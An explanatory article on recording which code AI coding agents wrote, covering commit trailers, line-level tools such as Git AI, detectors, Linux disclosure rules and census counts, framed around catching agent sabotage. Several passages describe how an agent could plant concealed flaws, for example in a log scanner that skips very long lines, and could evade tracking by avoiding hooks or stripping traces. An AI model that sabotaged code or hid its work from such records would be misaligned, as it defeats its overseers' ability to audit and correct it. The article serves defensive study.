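# Tracking AI-written code so that sabotage can be caught

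## What does tracking AI-written code involve, and how could it help catch sabotage?

Tracking AI-written code means keeping, or later recovering, evidence of which parts of a program an AI system wrote. Much of that code now comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run tests and submit changes with little human input. An agent might one day deliberately put a hidden flaw into software. People who know which changes came from agents can read those changes more carefully, and can look for related ones if something goes wrong. Tracking also has a more ordinary use in supply-chain auditing, which means checking everything that goes into a piece of software, including the parts that outsiders wrote. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, call identifying AI-generated contributions a prerequisite for such auditing.

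### One change, from edit to merge

Most projects keep their code in Git, a version-control system that stores a project's history as a series of commits. A commit is a saved set of edits with an author name, an email address and a message. Git takes the name and address from settings on the user's machine and does not check them.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a login page. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. A program called the harness sends the task to a language model, which returns a request to use a tool, such as to open a file, change some lines or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the developer's permission, and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished. Because every edit has gone through the harness, a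 complete record of the agent's work could exist at this point, but Git doesn't require anyone to keep one.

Many agents then commit the code themselves and add a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". A few put their own name in the author field instead. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that turns these traces off, and a developer can delete a trailer or commit the agent's edits by hand, in which case Git stores only the developer's name. Khosravani and Mockus use the term "silent" for agents that work under the developer's identity and leave no mark.

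On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, the developer or agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project, with a title and description for reviewers. The pull request is a second place to record authorship. The account that opened it may belong to an agent, and the tool may be named in a label or in the name of the branch (the separate line of work where the agent made its edits). OpenAI's agent, Codex, leaves most of its traces in pull requests and few in commits. Reviewers read the diff, the list of lines added and removed, and either ask for corrections or approve the request.

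Merging can obscure earlier records of which code an AI wrote. Some projects "squash" a pull request, which combines all its commits into one. If a person wrote two of those commits and an agent wrote three, the main history gets a single, partly AI-written commit, without the separate commits that showed which part was whose.

The number of AI-written commits a search finds depends heavily on which part of the commit it checks. In a snapshot of public repositories from October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for the agent's own author address found 28,154 of these (3.3%), and text in the commit messages identified the rest. Nobody knows how many more Claude Code commits left no trace.

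### Sabotage and ordinary bugs

Sabotage here means a deliberate, concealed flaw in code. It can look exactly like a bug, which is an honest mistake. For example, a program that scans an agent's activity log for dangerous commands might skip any line longer than 10,000 characters. A programmer might write it that way to save time, but so might an agent that planned to hide a command behind 10,000 characters of padding. The diff would be the same either way, so reading it wouldn't reveal the intent.

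However, success at finding bugs is weak evidence about finding sabotage. A saboteur can choose where the flaw goes and will prefer code that the tests do not reach. It also writes the description that reviewers read first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective analysis of past incidents on claude.ai, which found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before release. Those bugs were mistakes by skilled engineers who were not trying to deceive anyone. The share caught would probably be lower for flaws designed to pass review.

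How much harm a flaw does depends on where it is. In safety-critical software, such as the controls of a car or an infusion pump, it can injure people directly. In code that trains AI models, a flaw in the step that filters training data or scores a model's answers can change the resulting model. That change then affects all the model's later work, which may include writing the training code for its successor. Anthropic describes a possible future in which rare misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) compounds as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". The company says this is the part of the future it is least certain about. Monitoring code may be the most attractive target for sabotage, because a flaw there can hide whatever else an agent does.

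### How much code AI now writes

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, although the published figures measure different things. Anthropic states that as of May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Its attribution pipeline has gaps, and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated rather than typed by a person. Even though Anthropic builds the agent, runs the repository and has good reason to want an accurate count, it cannot attribute every line.

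Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers approve that code before Google uses it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). OpenAI has said more about how its staff use AI than about what share of its code AI writes. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and contribute code faster than before, while people still set the research priorities. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that use of Codex within OpenAI was nearly universal in the first half of 2026.

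Some published figures cover less or more than they seem to. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code by hand for over two months, but this describes only one engineer's practice. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported a September figure for research and development work, which is consistent with AI writing a much higher share of lines of code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code there. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the company-wide share of merged lines at that time nearer 50%, with 90% true of a minority of teams.

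Outside the laboratories, the best evidence comes from public projects. Robbes and colleagues examined 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that coding agents were in use in 22.20% to 28.66% of them on 21 February 2026. They left out copies of other projects, and each project needed at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months.

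The gap between the two percentages shows how missing records affect a count. For the lower one, Robbes and colleagues counted 15,467 projects that contained or referred to files that configure or instruct an agent, and another 12,951 that had no such files but had agent traces in their commits or pull requests. Together these make 28,418 projects, or 22.20%. Among the projects with files, only 61.03% also had visible agent commits. If agents are equally hard to detect in the projects without files, the 12,951 are only 61.03% of the true number there, which would be about 21,220. Adding the 15,467 gives the higher percentage, 28.66%. The assumption might be wrong in either direction, and the researchers call the result "a very rough approximation".

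The upward trend is clearer than the exact level. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same researchers, estimated 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025, and their update for the end of May 2026 gives 31.63% to 38.23%. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents "already ubiquitous" in a sample of newly created projects.

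None of these figures measure the share of code that AI wrote. A project counts as an adopter whether an agent wrote one commit or nearly all of them. Among the projects with agent files in the February data, 18.8% had visible agent involvement in more than a fifth of their commits since adoption, and about a third had none. EconoTimes notes that the share of AI-written code across the software industry remains unmeasured. The closest estimate comes from a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents guessed that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

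### From label to discovery

Tracking helps catch sabotage in three steps. A person or tool labels a change as AI-written, the project reviews the change more closely because of the label, and the closer review finds the flaw. That review might add a second reader, a specialist, or extra tests. If any step fails, the project is no better protected against the flaw than it would be with ordinary review.

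As an invented example, suppose ordinary review finds 20% of sabotaged changes and closer review finds 50%. If 80% of the sabotaged changes are labeled and get closer review, the project finds 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × 20%, or 44%, which is more than double the 20% that ordinary review finds alone. In general, the gain is the share of sabotaged changes that are labeled multiplied by the difference between the two detection rates, so even perfect labeling achieves nothing if closer review is no better than ordinary review.

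The share in that formula is the share of *sabotaged* changes that get labelled. Studies nearly always measure how well a method labels ordinary AI-written code, which nobody had a reason to disguise, but an agent that sabotages code has a reason to hide its traces. If it can remove them so that labels reach only 10% of the sabotaged changes, the project in the example finds 23% of those changes, hardly better than the 20% it finds with no labels. The total could even fall to 18.5% if reviewers came to trust unlabelled changes and read them less carefully, so that ordinary review found 15% instead of 20%.

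Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as agents produce more code. Where AI writes four-fifths of the changes, labeling code as AI-written does little to help reviewers decide where to begin.

The other use is tracing, which starts after someone has found a flaw. If the flaw was sabotage, there may be more of it, so investigators want to know what else the same agent wrote in the same session, from the same instructions, or with the same version of the model. Nobody has to decide within minutes whether to hold up a merge, so investigators can use slow methods and tolerate many false leads. But they need more detail, because knowing that an AI wrote a piece of code doesn't help much in a codebase where AI wrote nearly everything.

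### Where the evidence comes from

A provenance record is data, saved when code is written, that identifies the person, agent or model that wrote it. The simplest kind is a trailer in a commit message. Some tools also record the origin of individual lines. An attestation adds a cryptographic signature to a statement about how a piece of software was made, so that later tampering can be detected. Records can identify the source exactly, which no statistical method can do, but they work only if the tool creates them and nobody later removes them.

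A watermark is a statistical pattern in the code itself. A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and at most steps several tokens would work. A watermarking scheme uses a secret key to make the model slightly more likely to choose some of them. A single choice doesn't reveal the watermark, but over a long enough passage the favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance, and anyone with the key can test for the excess. The model's operator has to build this in, but developers who use the model don't have to do anything or even know about it.

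A detector is a classifier that estimates from the content of a change whether an AI wrote it, without needing anyone's cooperation. It is usually trained on examples of both AI-written and human-written code. Khosravani and Mockus list some of the signals detectors use: AI-written code tends to be more predictable to a language model, more uniform in style, and more repetitive in its longer sequences of tokens. The approach resembles stylometry, which identifies authors by measurable habits of style. Detectors can work on old code that has no records, and researchers have used them to estimate the share of AI-written code across many projects, such as 29% for Python functions. The result is always a probability, and a detector can mistake a person's tidy, predictable code for an AI's.

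### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes, including 200 written by AI, and runs a detector on all of them. These counts are again invented.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human-written | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of AI-written changes that the method flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of human-written changes that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that AI wrote, here 180 of 220, or about 82%. Precision depends on the share of changes that AI writes as well as on the detector, so a figure from one project does not apply to another where that share is different.

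F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the example it is 0.86. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a method cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything when most changes are human-written. Researchers also compute F1 for the human-written class, which is 0.96 here, and then average the two scores. Macro F1 counts the classes equally and is 0.91, while weighted F1 counts each by its size and is 0.94. The same detector's F1 on the same changes can therefore be reported as 0.86, 0.91 or 0.94, so anyone comparing papers first needs to check which F1 each one used.

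Precision is also much easier to measure than the detection rate. To check their search for agent traces, Robbes and colleagues read a sample of 399 commits that it had flagged. They judged 370 to be clear hits, 8 to be false and 19 to be borderline, and two no longer existed, so precision was high. But they could not use this sample to estimate how many AI-written commits the search had missed, because those look like human-written ones. Measuring the detection rate requires a set of changes whose authors are already known, and researchers usually create one by having models write code for it.

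### Who wrote it, and is it harmful?

Tracking AI-written code involves three questions that are often conflated: whether an AI wrote a change, which AI wrote it, and whether the change is harmful. Evidence can answer one without answering the next. An AGENTS.md file, which holds instructions for coding agents, is a good sign that a project uses an agent, but it does not identify the agent because, as Robbes and colleagues note, dozens of agents read that file. A commit trailer with the name Claude identifies a family of models but may omit the version, which an investigator would need if only one version had gone wrong.

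Knowing who wrote a change doesn't show whether it is sabotage. Most AI-written changes are harmless or contain honest mistakes, and people commit sabotage too, perhaps sometimes by using an agent. If a model is under suspicion, a record that it wrote a change is a reason to examine that code more closely. To tell whether the skipped log lines in the earlier example were a shortcut or sabotage, reviewers have to look at what the code does and how it came to be there.

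## How do development tools record which lines an AI wrote?

An agent's harness carries out every edit, so it can report exactly which lines the agent changed. Tools that keep these reports differ mainly in how detailed their records are. The least detailed records have one label for a whole commit, and the most detailed link each line to the conversation that produced it.

### Agent accounts and trailers

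The most visible way to record an AI's work is to give the agent its own account. GitHub's background agent, Copilot coding agent, appears as the author of every commit it makes, and the person who assigned the task appears as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Anyone who lists the project's history therefore sees the agent's name first.

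Agents that run on a developer's own machine usually list the developer as the author instead and name the agent in a trailer. Codex adds "Co-authored-by: Codex". Claude Code's default trailer can also name the model, as in "Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6", an example from brewpirate's copy of the settings reference. Developers can change the wording in the settings, for example to "AI". *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) recommends basing review rules on trailers, such as requiring two human approvals for every pull request written with Codex, because a team can check compliance from the commits.

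In 2026, the Linux kernel introduced a more detailed trailer, "Assisted-by". The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to add this line with the agent's name, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, for example "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". It forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" trailer, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, because only a human can legally certify that. The human submitter must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

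Trailers are part of the commit message, so they go wherever the commit goes and can be read without extra software. But a trailer applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the agent wrote, or how many. It also doesn't record what the developer asked for.

### Links to the conversation

A session link provides some of that history. A session is one conversation between a developer and an agent, including the agent's tool calls. According to VelvetShark, Claude Code adds a link to the session when a commit or pull request comes from its cloud service or from a "Remote Control" session. Enterprise DNA's *Claude Code's default commit-URL stamping draws a contentious HN thread* reports that every commit gets a link by default, but VelvetShark's account is more specific and describes the setting that controls the link. GitHub adds a similar link for Copilot's agent, in a trailer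 called "Agent-Logs-Url".

The conversation can help explain why the agent made a change, which a diff doesn't show. For the log scanner that skips very long lines, the session might show that the developer asked for a faster scanner, or that the agent added the limit without being asked. That wouldn't prove intent, but it would give an investigator somewhere to start.

But the commit holds only a link to the conversation. If the conversation is gone, or the investigator can't access it, the link is useless. One link also covers the whole commit, so someone has to work out which message led to which line.

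Developers can switch off both the trailer and the link, although existing commits keep theirs. According to Claude Code's settings documentation, centrally managed settings override any that a user chooses, so an employer could presumably lock the attribution text for all its staff. It would still need another way to stop them from rewriting commit messages in Git.

### Line-level tracking in Git AI

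Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records authorship for each line. It works with Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and several other agents. The process, which Git AI describes in its documentation and Git AI explains further in its post on version 1.0, goes like this:

1. Just before an agent edits a file, the harness runs a hook, a small program that it starts at set moments. The hook takes a snapshot called a checkpoint. Git AI attributes everything that has changed since the previous checkpoint to a person.
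2. The agent makes its edit, and a second hook takes another checkpoint. Git AI attributes the difference between the two snapshots to the agent, and records the model and the prompt.
3. The checkpoints stay on the developer's machine until the next commit. Git AI then condenses them into an authorship log, which lists the line ranges from each session, file by file. In the documentation's example, one session wrote lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file and another wrote line 9 and lines 22–30. The log also names the agent, the model and the human author for each session, and gives an address for the full conversation.
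4. Git AI attaches the log to the commit as a Git note. Notes are a standard Git feature for adding text to a commit without altering the commit.

To look up a line, Git AI runs `git blame`, the standard command that finds the commit that last changed each line of a file. It then opens the authorship log for that commit and checks whether the line falls within an agent's range. If it does, the display shows the agent instead of the person.

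Keeping the logs attached to commits is harder. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long number computed from the commit's contents, and the note that stores a log is attached to one hash. Many everyday operations replace commits with new ones that have different hashes. A rebase, for example, replays a branch's commits on top of a newer version of the project, and the notes remain attached to the old commits.

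Git AI therefore rewrites its logs after each such operation, typically within 5 to 100 milliseconds. After a rebase, it takes the attributions from the end of the original branch, goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to the original authors. When a developer squashes several commits, Git AI merges their logs into one. For a cherry-pick, which copies a commit to another branch, it uses blame to find the AI-written lines among those copied. The documentation lists a few commands as known gaps, including `git mv`, which renames files, and `filter-branch`, which rewrites a project's history in bulk. Squashing with the merge button on a hosting site needs separate support because it happens on the site's servers rather than on the developer's laptop.

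Checkpoints have only two labels, AI and human, so an edit that no agent reports is labeled human, even if it came from an agent that Git AI doesn't support. An agent can also change files by running shell commands, which bypass its editing tools. According to Git AI's general documentation, its hooks cover shell commands, but its *Claude Code* page lists hooks only for the tools that write and edit files. If an agent changed a file through a command with no hook, the next checkpoint would credit the change to the developer.

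### Agent Trace, a shared format

Git AI is a working tool with its own log format. *Agent Trace* is only a specification, meant to let different tools read each other's records. The company behind the Cursor code editor published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a request for comments.

An Agent Trace record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the line ranges each conversation produced in that file. The record can label the contributor for a conversation or range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can give an exact model identifier. "Mixed" covers AI output that a person edited, or human code that an AI edited. Git AI's checkpoints have no equivalent label.

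A valid record needs only a version, an identifier, a time, a file and a line range. It can leave out the model, the conversation's address and the commit, so it might show that an AI wrote lines 1–50 of a file without showing which AI or which version of the file.

Cursor deliberately left legal ownership, the origin of the model's training data and any judgement of code quality out of the specification. The specification also doesn't settle where to store records or what to do with them after a rebase or merge, which is where Git AI's makers put much of their effort. It allows each range to include a hash of its text, so that a tool can recognise the same lines after they move, but changing a single character changes the hash. The specification is also unfinished. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so Cursor's example record, marked 0.1.0, would fail validation.

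### One file, from the agent to the formatter

Suppose an agent writes a new file of 150 lines and commits it with a trailer. A developer, Maya, then rewrites the last 50 lines and commits them under her own name. She squashes the branch into one commit, so Git records her as the author of all 150 lines. A month later her colleague Tom runs a formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code. It changes 40 of the agent's lines and 20 of Maya's in place.

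| | After the squash | After the formatter |
|---|---|---|
| `git blame` | Maya: 150 | Maya: 90; Tom: 60 |
| Trailer | AI involved somewhere in all 150, if the squashed commit kept the trailer | AI involved somewhere in 90; no label on 60 |
| Line-level log | Agent: 100; Maya: 50 | Agent: 60; Maya: 30; the other 60 depend on the tool |

Ordinary git blame never shows the agent. The commit trailer is more accurate, but after the formatter has run, it attributes 90 lines to the agent, including 30 that Maya wrote, and misses 40 that came from the agent.

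The line-level log is exact until Tom's commit. After that, the count depends on whom the tool credits with the formatter's changes. Git AI is meant to preserve attribution through reformatting, which would give the correct answer of 100 lines for the agent, but its makers do not explain how it labels a formatter's edits. If it applies the ordinary checkpoint rule, the 60 reformatted lines count as human-written because no agent reported them, and the agent's total falls to 60. If Tom had asked an agent to run the formatter, the same rule would credit all 60 to that agent and raise the AI total to 120. One workaround is to have `git blame` skip the formatting commit, so that it traces every line back to the squashed commit and its log.

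Agent Trace could fail earlier, when the commits are squashed. Its record would refer to the agent's original commit, but git blame would then lead to the new, combined commit. The lookup would find nothing unless the tool had also written a record for that commit.

Even when the totals are correct, some of Maya's 50 lines might be the agent's code with only a variable name changed. The log would attribute those lines to her, so a flaw in one of them would look like hers. Reviewers who use line-level labels to decide what to read closely would be wise to include the lines labeled human-written that are next to the agent's.

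### Why Git AI does not guess from style

Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* says that agents report exactly which lines they wrote, for the most accurate attribution possible. Git AI's documentation calls "detecting" AI code, such as by its style, an anti-pattern, a common approach that causes more trouble than it solves. The project began when its founder wanted to know how much of his own code came from AI. Cursor and Claude Code reported how many lines they had inserted, but those numbers never came close to GitHub's count of the lines he had added. To get a reliable figure, he needed to follow each line from the agent's edit into the finished program.

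When the agent cooperates, there is a strong case against guessing which lines it wrote, because the harness can record them directly. A detector can only estimate this, and it can't recover the prompt or the session. But the promised accuracy applies only to code that passed through a working hook. Old code has no log, nor does code from a machine without Git AI, and an agent can try to avoid the hooks to hide its work. In those cases, guessing from the code itself may be the only option, so rejecting detection makes more sense for a company measuring its own AI use than for an investigator looking for sabotage.

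### When a model developer owns the recorder

Git AI is now part of OpenAI, according to a banner on Git AI's website. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a summary of an article in The New Stack, reported in September that the founders were joining the Codex team to build tools that show companies how well agents perform and what the companies get for their money. In November OpenAI announced that it would acquire Pierre, which makes Code Storage. OpenAI could then supply the agent, the software that records the agent's work, and the place where customers keep the code.

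Git AI depended on the agents' vendors even before it was sold, because it relied on reports from harnesses they had built. Now Codex's vendor also maintains the software that turns every agent's reports into records, including those from Codex's competitors Claude Code and Cursor. If the software undercounted how often people had to rewrite Codex's code, Codex would look better in the comparisons that customers use to choose an agent.

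The conflict of interest is narrower when the goal is to catch sabotage. OpenAI has good reason to find out if one of its models is hiding flaws, and a tool that its own staff maintain may get better access to Codex. The conflict arises when a customer suspects that an OpenAI model damaged the customer's product. OpenAI might then be worse off if the record confirmed the suspicion, and the customer would want evidence that OpenAI could not have influenced.

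Git AI's design partly protects the customer. The code is open source, and *Agent Blame. Track AI-code in your repos* explains that the logs sit in the customer's own repository in an open format, so the customer can read them without OpenAI's permission and keep copies. The conversations are less protected. They can be stored on the developer's machine, on a server the customer runs, or in Git AI's cloud, where a company with an interest in the outcome holds them. The notes are also easy to alter, because changing a note doesn't change the commit's hash, whereas changing a trailer does. Signed attestations can make changes to notes detectable.

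If agents write much of the recording software, an agent that wanted to hide its work could also try to plant a flaw in it. A sample dashboard on Git AI's website lists a pull request that rewrites attribution code as 88% AI-written, with Codex as the agent, though the figures may be only illustrative.

### Disclosure rules in open-source projects

A recording tool helps only if contributors use it. Open-source projects can't control their contributors' laptops, so they can only set rules.

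Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-written contributions in April 2024, and in May 2024 the operating system NetBSD began requiring written approval from its core team before anyone committed such code. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI-written contributions because of concerns about quality, copyright and licensing. Posch gives no count, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Robbes and colleagues' finding that at least a fifth of the GitHub projects they examined used agents. It may be truer of large, long-established projects. A ban is worse for record-keeping than having no rule, because it gives contributors who use an agent anyway a reason to conceal it. Where a project has no rule, the record depends on each tool's default settings and whether the contributor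 has changed them.

The Linux kernel began requiring contributors to disclose AI use with Linux 7.0, under a rule that grew out of a maintainers' meeting in 2025, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. By July 2026 the rule was drawing criticism from within the project. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, argued that naming models gave AI companies free advertising and that most people outside the core group did not disclose their AI use anyway. Brauner would have preferred no disclosure rule, but proposed shortening the disclosure trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model) so that reviewers would still know to take care.

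The shorter trailer would be nearly as useful to reviewers, but maintainers could no longer use it to find everything that one version of a model had contributed. In the same discussion, the developer Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording how the contributor had used the model, for instance for design, code or tests. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* raised the more basic problem that at least one maintainer was already deleting the trailers before accepting patches.

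Maintainers decided to drop the requirement at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The patch that removes it had not been merged as of 16 October, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Sasha Levin, who proposed the patch, pointed out that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried the trailer, while developers believed AI use was much wider. In July, someone replying to Brauner had counted about half that share, 5%, in an early version of Linux 7.2.

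Another kernel developer, Laurent Pinchart, objected that the project needs clear expectations about AI even if some contributors ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, answered that rules against using particular tools are stupid and that what matters is whether developers understand their code. But a disclosure rule doesn't forbid any tool, so Torvalds's answer does not really address Pinchart's point. Levin's argument is stronger, because maintainers gain little from checking for a trailer they cannot rely on.

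Contributors are still asked to disclose their use of such tools under a separate kernel document on generated content, according to a reply to the removal patch. Maintainers also still want to know how a patch was made, but they want this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Reviewers will see that email, but Git does not store it with the commits, so someone investigating a flaw years later would have to find it in the mailing-list archive. LPAR complains that nobody will be able to tell readily whether AI-generated code introduced a defect, which is probably true for anyone working from the Git history alone.

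### Legal duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificially generated, in a machine-readable format. The article does not mention source code. The duty could extend to code, since code is text, but the Act's stated concerns are misinformation, fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers, which have little to do with a commit to a software project. The article also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, but an agent that writes a whole feature would probably not qualify.

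Even on the broad reading, Article 50 would add little to the records described here. It requires the company that provides the AI system to mark its output, but it does not require a software project to keep the mark once a developer has committed the code. The mark would have to show that the code came from an AI, but not which model version or session produced it. The article also requires people who publish AI-generated text to disclose that an AI generated it, but only if the text is meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, which would rarely include a program.

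In the United States, copyright is one reason to keep records. LPAR quotes Copyright Office guidance that anyone registering a work that includes AI-generated text should claim only the parts a human wrote. A software company that registers its code would need to know which parts those are. LPAR also argues that nobody could enforce Linux's licence without such records, though it acknowledges that the courts have not settled the law.

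## How often are those records missing or wrong?

Khosravani and Mockus made the largest attempt so far to count the traces that coding agents leave. Their June 2026 census uses World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and smaller sites. They searched three snapshots of the archive, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and merged copies of the same project to avoid counting a commit twice.

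### Four kinds of trace

Some agents commit from their own accounts, so searching for an account's email address finds their commits. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had 7,972 such commits in the first snapshot. Other agents, such as the one from the coding service Replit, put a fixed phrase or trailer in the commit message. A third group alters the author's name. Aider, another open-source agent, adds "(aider)" to the developer's name, and searching for that suffix found 355 developers and 25,215 commits. Only four projects in the archive had an Aider configuration file, so searching for configuration files would have missed nearly all of this work.

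The last group leaves a configuration file and almost nothing else. GitHub Copilot's instruction file was in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of Copilot. Cursor's file was in 28,909 projects, and the researchers found no Cursor commits.

Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of the results by hand to see how often these searches were right. They report 495 labels, although the sample sizes they list add up to 485. The table gives the precision of each search, with the number of items checked in brackets.

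| Trace | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 100% (92) | 100% (92) |
| Phrase or trailer in the message | 75.0% (80) | 90.5% (95) |
| Altered author name | 78.9% (38) | 86.8% (38) |
| Configuration file | no figure | 92.0% (50) |

The samples are small. For author names in October 2025, the 95% confidence interval runs from 63.7% to 88.9%. The figure for configuration files measures only whether the file was a real one for that agent, and a project can keep such a file without ever running the agent.

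Some of the errors have simple causes. A search for the author name "Claude" also finds people named Claude, and an early search for "codex" matched commits about unrelated things with that name. An incomplete search can also miss nearly all of an agent's commits. In the October 2025 data, "Generated by Replit" matched four commits. Adding Replit's usual trailer, "Replit-Commit-Author", to the search raised the count to 312,705.

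### Why the Claude Code total is a lower bound

Two searches found the 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 snapshot. A search for the agent's own address found 28,154, or 3.3% of the total. A search for phrases and trailers in commit messages found 821,824 more, along with 21,971 that the address search had also found. (The 28,154 and 821,824 add up to 179 fewer than the published total.) The address search did little better in the April 2026 snapshot, where it found 4.0% of the total.

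The overlap between the two searches gives a rough idea of how many commits both missed. Of the 28,154 commits under Claude's own address, the message search found 78%. If it also found 78% of all the other Claude Code commits, the true total would be about 1.08 million. But this estimate assumes that the two traces go missing independently. A developer who commits the agent's edits by hand leaves neither trace, and comparing the searches can't show how many people do that. Khosravani and Mockus therefore call their total a lower bound and say that the true detection rate is unknown.

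False matches inflate the total. The October precision for message searches, averaged over several agents and excluding Replit's four commits, was 77.6%. If that figure held for Claude Code, about 184,000 of the 821,824 extra commits would be false matches, and the lower bound would fall to roughly 666,000. The address search would still have missed more than 95% of those remaining commits.

A correct match also doesn't always mean the agent wrote the whole commit. Among 146 correct matches from the message searches, the researchers judged that people had written seven of the commits and credited the agent as co-author.

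### Pull requests and commits show different agents

Khosravani and Mockus compared their commits with AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. The two sources show almost opposite patterns of agent use.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
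| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The pull requests end in July 2025 and the commits in October, a difference too small to explain gaps this large. The researchers attribute the gaps to how people run the agents. Codex and Cursor work in the cloud and submit pull requests, and the agent's name disappears from the commit history when a project squashes those pull requests. Claude Code usually commits directly from a developer's machine.

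Pull requests and commits also mostly point to different repositories. AIDev lists 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests, and the commit search found Codex in only 37 of them. Looking only at pull requests misses 79% of the repositories where commits show Claude Code was used. The exception is Devin, which uses both pull requests and commits. Both searches found it in the same 3,657 repositories.

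Even for a single agent, the choice of record affects what kind of work an auditor sees. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. An auditor looking for sabotage in bug fixes could therefore be misled by pull requests alone. Pull requests are also stored on the hosting site, so someone with only a copy of the Git repository may not have them.

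Configuration files reveal additional projects that have neither kind of record. In April 2026, 21,078 projects had a Claude configuration file, and 63.6% of these had at least one commit with a Claude label. Robbes and colleagues found a similar share, 61.03%, for agents in general. The remaining projects may have stopped using Claude, never started, or used it without leaving a label.

### When VS Code credited Copilot for human work

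A label can also be false. In March 2026, Microsoft added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that puts "Co-authored-by: Copilot" on commits containing AI-generated code, and left it off by default. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that Microsoft product manager Courtney Webster submitted a pull request in April to change the default.

Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* dates the new default, "all", to 16 April. This setting credited Copilot whenever AI had been involved in any way, even if the AI had generated none of the code. The German technology site heise found a different default, "chatAndAgent", when it tried version 1.118 for *WTF*, so the behaviour may have varied between versions.

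A bug also made VS Code add the label to commits by people who had not used Copilot, including some who had switched off all of the editor's AI features. Many didn't know the label had been added. In the Hacker News thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, one developer said they noticed it only after a pull request was open. Windows Central quotes another user who feared that people could lose their jobs if they appeared to have used an AI tool that their employer had not approved.

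Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised for turning the feature on "without sufficient upfront validation". Vasyura denied any ill intent and said that some customers expect VS Code to label AI-generated code, as many similar tools do. Vasyura also said that the change was reversed because of the bug, not the backlash. According to TechRadar, the reversal took effect in version 1.119. Microsoft's account is in issue 314311 of the VS Code repository.

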